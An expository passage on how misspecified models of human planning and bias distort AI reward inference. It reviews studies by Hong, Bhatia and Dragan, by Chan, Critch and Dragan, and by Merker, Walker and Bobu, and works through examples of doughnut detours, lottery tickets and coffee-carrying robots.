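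In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove that the inferred reward function can be badly wrong however closely the assumed planner matches the person's real one in every situation. This result applies to tasks with a continuous range of actions, such as choosing how hard to press a pedal. If a single number between 0 and 1 describes the reward function, the estimate can be off by more than 0.7.

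In one example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and her reward function determines whether she prefers high or low numbers. The system assumes she is noisily rational. This is almost correct, but if she strongly prefers low numbers, she is a billion times more likely than the system predicts to pick from one extremely narrow band. If that band is around 0.9 and she picks a number in it, her choice is overwhelming evidence that she prefers low numbers, but the system concludes that she prefers high ones. The band can be so narrow that the system's model of how she chooses hardly differs overall from how she actually chooses.

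Real biases are unlikely to be arranged this way, at exactly the acts the system happens to observe. The encouraging theorem excludes such cases with a condition called *strong log-concavity*. Roughly, once an increase in some reward has made an act less likely, a further increase must not make it more likely again. Someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets even better. Under this condition,

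expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × average divergence between the planners' policies,

where c measures how sharply the probability of the person's acts depends on her reward function. The *divergence* is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, averaged over the situations she actually gets into.

The condition excludes some ordinary people, such as Beth, who took a detour to avoid a doughnut shop. With the distances used earlier, she takes the direct road if the café is worth less than 11 to her, because she is going for the doughnut. Between 11 and 24, she takes the detour. Above 24, she takes the direct road again, because she can trust herself to walk past the shop. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that simple navigation problems can break the condition.

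The limit can also be too loose to be useful. For a short-sighted person, the proven limit on the divergence is proportional to the error in the assumed discount factor. Suppose she has four possible acts and rewards of at most 1, and the system assumes a discount factor of 0.9 when hers is 0.8. The formula then allows a divergence of up to 40, but the divergence between someone who always does the same thing and a model that picks among four acts at random is only 1.4.

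Their experiments are more reassuring than the formula. In grid mazes and a game of landing a spacecraft, they simulated people who were short-sighted, overconfident about their control or still learning. Small differences between the assumed and simulated behaviour led to small errors in the inferred reward. They also recorded ten people playing the landing game. These players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. As the researchers made the assumed planner more like the players, the estimate of where they were trying to land improved.

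This case was easy because the only thing to infer was the position of the landing pad, which the researchers already knew. They also assume throughout that the right planner would identify a single reward function, and they set aside the problem of finding that planner from behaviour alone.

### Mistakes that reveal more

Using the wrong kind of planner can do much more damage than getting a detail wrong. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality, including noise, optimism, loss aversion and several forms of short-sightedness. They found that a system that wrongly assumed noisy rationality could do worse than one that ignored the behaviour.

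This is possible because a wrong planner can make a system confident as well as mistaken. Suppose a system starts with even odds on whether a woman prefers salad or doughnuts. Chan and colleagues score it by the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the truth, so lower scores are better. If it learns nothing from her lunches, it scores ln 2, or about 0.7. If it misinterprets them and becomes 99 per cent sure of the wrong answer, it scores ln 100, or about 4.6.

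If the learner assumes the right planner, though, a bias can make behaviour more revealing, as it did with Beth's detour. Chan and colleagues tested how widely this holds in small random environments. Seven of the eight kinds of irrationality had some setting that revealed more about the reward function than perfect rationality did. The exception was their version of loss aversion.

In a driving simulation, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars whichever of four reward functions she had, so her driving revealed almost nothing about which one it was. A driver who planned only three or five steps ahead would leave the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed, and merge if she didn't. The average scores correspond to giving the correct reward function a probability of about 50 per cent with a three-step driver, 44 per cent with a five-step driver and 25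 per cent with a seven-step driver, which is no better than guessing among the four.

Knowing the type of bias, without its exact strength, was usually enough for the system to do much better than it did by assuming noisy rationality. Even assuming the wrong form of short-sightedness helped. This fits Hong and colleagues' result, since a roughly correct model of a bias predicts behaviour much better than a model with no bias.

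All these people were simulated, because the researchers could not check the estimates against real people's true reward functions without making assumptions about the same biases.

### Keeping several explanations in play

Because a single wrong planner can be damaging, a system might do better to keep several planner-reward pairs, give each a probability and choose the act with the highest average reward. Armstrong and Mindermann think it is desirable in some settings to stay close to agnostic, because a misspecified model can lead a system to make disastrous decisions with high confidence.

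The system can't keep every pair that fits, though. If it gave each pair and its negative equal weight, their rewards would cancel and every act would have an average reward of zero. So somebody has to exclude some pairs or make them improbable. The chime example shows that making a pair improbable may not be enough when the system averages over very large rewards.

Asking questions can narrow down the pairs that are left. Suppose the assistant thinks the woman is equally likely to enjoy the lottery or to misjudge her chance of winning. Buying her a ticket has an expected value of 0.5 × 50p − 0.5 × £1 = −25p, so the assistant cancels. If it could ask her and always get the truth, it would buy a ticket only if she enjoys the lottery, for an average gain of 25p a week.

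If her answer is right only 80 per cent of the time, the gain falls to 10p. If it is right two-thirds of the time or less, asking her gains nothing, because buying isn't worthwhile even when she says yes.

As with the passers-by who judged the chocolate customer, somebody has to supply a figure for how reliable her answers are. Someone who misjudges her chance of winning may sincerely say that she buys the ticket for fun. Suppose the engineers assume that her answers are right 80 per cent of the time when they are no better than a coin toss. The assistant will then buy tickets half the time for no good reason and lose her 12.5p a week on average, so she would have been better off if it had never asked.

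*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) makes this kind of assumption explicit for robots that learn from demonstrations. Someone showing a robot how to carry coffee may keep the coffee away from a laptop but forget to keep it away from people. The robot first works out which features of the task the person demonstrated carefully, which they neglected and which are irrelevant. It keeps what it learned about the first group, discards its estimates for the neglected features and assumes the irrelevant ones hardly matter. It then shows the person pairs of movements that differ in the neglected features, tells them which features to focus on and asks which movement they prefer.

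The robot interprets her choice using a separate rationality parameter for each feature. It sets this parameter to zero for every feature it didn't ask her to consider, which assumes that those features didn't influence her answer. In simulations, correcting the robot's starting beliefs improved on the standard method by up to 30.8 per cent when the robot could ask only a few questions. The simulated people attended to exactly the features the robot mentioned, so the assumption was true by design. In a study with real users, correcting the starting beliefs and telling users which features to consider each improved the robot's estimates, which suggests that people follow such instructions reasonably well.

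People may not always consider only the feature a robot asks them about. Suppose a robot carrying hot coffee asks a woman to choose between two movements, thinking only about how close the coffee comes to her. One movement brings it close to her, and the other keeps it away from her but passes over a laptop. If she chooses the first to protect the laptop, the robot will take her answer as evidence that she doesn't mind having hot coffee near her.
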